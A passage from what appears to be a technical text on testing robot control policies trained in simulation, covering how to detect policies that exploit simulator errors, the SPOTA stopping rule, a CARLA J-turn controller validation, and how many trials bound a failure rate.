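where S_d is the success rate under that perturbation, and S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest rates across all of them. Suppose a policy in simulation succeeds 90% of the time under changed lighting, 70% under changed friction and 50% under added delay. The sensitivities are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the real success rates are 80%, 40% and 60%, the sensitivities are 0, 1 and 0.5. The simulator then understates the importance of friction, even though its average success rate is only 10 points too high.

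### Return, violations and behaviour

Suppose an engineer suspects that a walking robot is using the sinking-foot exploit. The engineer builds a test simulator that corrects only this contact error and compares three policies. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Policy | Nominal return | Return with contact corrected | Steps with a sunken foot | Steps over the force limit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
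| Nominal training | 15 | 4 | 40% | 6% | 1.5 m/s |
| Perturbed, exploit removed | 10 | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1.2 m/s |
| Perturbed, only more cautious | 10 | 4 | 30% | 1% | 0.8 m/s |

Both perturbed policies have a lower nominal return and fewer violations than the first policy. Only the corrected simulator and the record of the feet show that the third policy still uses the exploit, but at a lower speed. If the speed can be commanded, running all three policies at the same speed makes the comparison clearer.

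Return and speed tracking aren't enough to tell whether the exploit is gone. Fey and colleagues' running policies on the real G1 are an example. The baseline tracked commanded speeds of 1.0 to 2.5 m/s about as well as a policy trained with the corrected motor model, but the latter used about 20% less torque. At a commanded 3.0 m/s, the baseline triggered the robot's motor overheating protection after a few seconds, while the other policy ran at 3.13 m/s.

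Success and safety also need a combined measure. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. A policy that ends every episode immediately may have no violations, but it fails every episode by this measure. Suppose a policy reaches its goal in 80 of 100 episodes and stays within its safety budget in 85. Based on those two rates alone, it could have done both in anywhere from 65 to 80 episodes.

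For walking, Singh gave each step the score

exp(−[‖v − c‖² + (ω − c_ω)²] / 0.25),

where v and ω are the robot's velocity and turning rate, and c and c_ω are the commanded values. Every step after a fall scores 0. The original team's policy averaged 0.942 and a motionless robot averaged 0.069, so this score separates walking from staying upright.

### SPOTA's stopping rule

A test on fresh variants can also determine when training stops. Muratore and colleagues built Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment (SPOTA) on their analysis of the simulation optimisation bias. SPOTA estimates a policy's optimality gap, which is how far its average return falls below that of the best possible policy for the whole distribution of simulators.

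The best possible policy is unknown, so SPOTA compares the policy with others that have had the advantage of training on the test variants:

1. Draw a set of simulator variants and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw a fresh set and train a reference policy on it, starting from the candidate's weights. Do this 20 times.
3. Run the candidate and each reference in the reference's own variants, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and subtract the candidate's return from the reference's.
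4. If a reference does worse than the candidate in a variant, try the other references there. If none does better, set the difference to zero.
5. Resample the differences 1,000 times with replacement and compute an upper 95% confidence bound on their mean.
6. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, increase the number of variants in each set and start again.

The bound in step 5 is 2Ḡ − Q, where Ḡ is the mean difference and Q is the 5th percentile of the resampled means. For example, a mean of 40 and a 5th percentile of 34 give a bound of 46. Muratore and colleagues set the threshold at 50 for the ball-balancer. Its episodes had 2,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so 50 is 2.5% of the largest possible undiscounted return.

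The references add a lot of training. Each round takes 21 training runs, and with the starting set sizes (five variants for the candidate and one for each reference), only a fifth of the training data goes into the policy that the engineer will use.

Muratore and colleagues tested the policies on two real systems without further training. On the ball-balancer, each policy had four seconds to bring a ball to the centre of a tilting plate, starting five times from each of eight positions. On the cart-pole, each policy had to keep a pole upright for eight seconds after another controller had swung it up, in ten trials. Policies trained on the nominal simulator solved both tasks in simulation but failed in all but 2 trials on the real ball-balancer and in every trial on the real cart-pole. Policies from SPOTA and EPOpt, which trains on the worst fraction of runs, transferred in most cases.

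These results support randomisation more than they support the stopping rule, because EPOpt, which lacks the rule, also transferred. A better test of the rule would compare the policies SPOTA accepts with the earlier candidates it rejects.

The main limit is that the candidate's and the references' variants come from the same distribution. If every variant lets a sinking foot gain energy, the candidate and the references can all learn to use it. Their returns then hardly differ, so the estimated gap is close to zero. Muratore and colleagues state that SPOTA assumes the distribution covers the real system, which nobody can guarantee. All their policies transferred less well to the cart-pole, which they attribute to effects missing from the simulator, such as wear on a plastic pinion.

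### The stunt-controller validation

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, November 2026) tested a policy called G-Maneuver under conditions that its training never varied. The policy performs a J-turn, in which a car reverses, spins 180 degrees and drives on in the direction it was already travelling. It is a schedule of five fixed commands with rules for when to switch between them. Its developers had tuned it on dry asphalt from one starting state and reported 90.11% success.

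The new tests ran 1,152 trials in the driving simulator CARLA, one for each combination of four weather conditions, four waiting times before the start, four reverse-speed thresholds, three heading thresholds, day or night, and three follow-up times. The car turned 180 degrees, give or take 10, in 215 trials (18.7%). The success rate fell to 16.9% (195 trials) when the team also required the car to be recoverable, meaning that it had nearly stopped rotating and sliding when the controller handed over.

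The drop from 90.11% overstates the effect of changed road conditions because the test also changed the speed and heading thresholds, which are part of the policy and determine when it switches commands. Six of the twelve threshold combinations, covering half the trials, never passed. The best combination passed 56.2% of its trials, or 75% if the trials with the shortest wait are excluded. None of the trials with the shortest wait passed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. A cleaner test would keep the trained thresholds and vary only the surroundings and the starting state.

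The low success rate also doesn't prove that the policy exploited its simulator. A schedule tuned to one starting state can fail from another even if the simulator modelled the first one correctly.

At a reverse-speed threshold of 10 m/s, the policy passed some trials at every heading threshold, but at 6 m/s it passed only at the lowest heading threshold. Testing one threshold at a time could have missed this interaction. The day-or-night setting and the follow-up time served as controls because neither should affect the manoeuvre. Acceptance stayed between 16.7% and 17.2% at all their settings, which suggests that the test equipment did not cause the other differences.

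Changing the pass mark reversed a ranking. The built-in score in CARLA's test setup accepted any final heading within 25 degrees of the target and included the time after the hand-over. One threshold combination scored best on it, with 54.2% success, but never completed the turn under the stricter test. The car typically stopped rotating at 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way.

The team then drove two J-turns with a real car at about 6 m/s. The car turned by 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within the tolerance. The team had chosen conditions that the simulator predicted to be safe, so these trials provide little evidence about the predicted failures. The simulated car had several times the real car's peak sideways acceleration but only about a tenth of its roll. The higher simulated speed explains part of the difference in acceleration, but harder cornering should produce more roll,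 so the simulated suspension is probably too stiff. Tests of force or roll limits in this simulator would therefore be unreliable.

### How many trials are enough

If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. *Physical AI* (2026) gives bounds of 13.9% for 20 trials and 5.8% for 50. By the same formula, the bound after two successful J-turns is 78%.

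One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. Getting it back below 1% would take a total of 473 trials with no second failure. The engineer has to choose the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good makes the bound too low. Sequential tests correct for repeated checking, so they allow an early stop.

The bound of 1% applies only to the tested distribution. Suppose all 300 trials use floors with a friction between 0.52 and 0.73, but 5% of the floors in deployment are more slippery and the policy always fails on them. The real failure rate is then at least 5%, and more trials on the original floors would not reveal it. Splitting the 300 trials evenly among twelve conditions also raises the bound for each condition to 11.3%, even if the policy never fails in that condition's 25 trials.

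The trials must also be independent. *Physical AI* warns that a shared setup, the same operator or continuous operation can make the results of robot trials correlated. Three hundred runs on one afternoon with one freshly charged battery mostly test the policy under that afternoon's conditions.

GS and colleagues compute an exact upper bound on the failure rate at every point on a grid of sensor and motor noise levels, and accept the levels where the bound is below a chosen threshold. The bound also works when some trials fail. With many grid points, some can pass by luck, so the engineer should repeat the test with fresh trials at any point that matters.

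Comparing two policies can take more trials than people expect. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes one policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another that succeeded in 11 of 17 (65%). Despite that gap, there is still an 11% probability that the second policy is better.

Testing both policies on the same scenarios helps because differences in scenario difficulty then cancel out. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) counts the scenarios in which only one of two policies succeeds. If only the perturbed policy succeeds in 40 of 300 scenarios and only the nominal policy succeeds in 12, their success rates differ by 28/300, or 9.3 percentage points.

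*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that can replace some real trials with simulated ones. It pairs simulated trials with real ones and corrects the simulated results. This reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when the paired results agree closely, but not at all when they are unrelated.

### Diagnosing a failed test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
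|---|---|---|
| Return is high in every variant but drops in the second simulator or on the real system | The exploit lies outside the perturbed parameters | Find the shared error, then correct or perturb it |
| Return holds inside the training bounds and drops just outside them, where real values occur | The budget is too small | Measure again and widen the bounds |
| Return drops when the test removes or reduces the noise | The policy relies on the added noise | Vary the noise level between episodes and include episodes without noise |
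| Return is high in the training variants but low in new ones drawn from the same ranges | A policy with memory recognises the training variants | Draw new variants throughout training and change some values during episodes |
| There are few falls or violations, but the task makes no progress | Training has collapsed into inaction | Remove impossible variants, reduce the penalties or increase the budget gradually |

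Fey and colleagues' jumping experiment looks like a case of the first failure. They trained one policy with pushes and with perturbed friction, joint-angle readings and centre of mass, and another in a simulator with a learned correction for the motors. Both learned to imitate a recorded jump and worked on the real robot. After further training with a reward for height, the first policy failed on landing, while the second jumped higher and landed stably. Fey and colleagues consider this consistent with the first policy exploiting errors in the motor model, which its perturbations did not cover. They found those errors by replaying recorded commands in the simulator and comparing the motion with the real robot's. This method can also help with other missing effects.

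A budget can also be too small because conditions have changed since the engineer measured them. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) records the policy on the real robot, fits a learned simulator to the recordings and trains the policy further in that simulator, rather than widening the bounds. This avoids the caution that very wide bounds can cause. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that such caution may persist even on a robot that matches the nominal simulator. But the learned simulator has its own errors, so the engineer has to repeat the whole test on the retrained policy.

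The light-seeking robot in the 1995 noise experiment is an example of the third failure, because it needed doubled noise to move forward. Sweeping the noise level from zero to twice the training level would have exposed this dependence in simulation, but testing only with more noise than in training would not have.

A policy with memory can infer its dynamics, as in *Non-Prehensile Aerial Manipulation using Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If it trains on a dozen fixed simulator variants, the same memory can let it recognise each one and use a separate exploit in each. Testing the policy on variants it hasn't seen reveals this. Changing the friction halfway through an episode instead tests whether the policy keeps checking its estimate of the dynamics.

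In a table of violations, a policy that does nothing is easy to mistake for a safe one. A policy may also do nothing because the task is impossible under the chosen perturbations. The engineer can rule this out if a policy trained with a smaller budget makes progress on the same variants.
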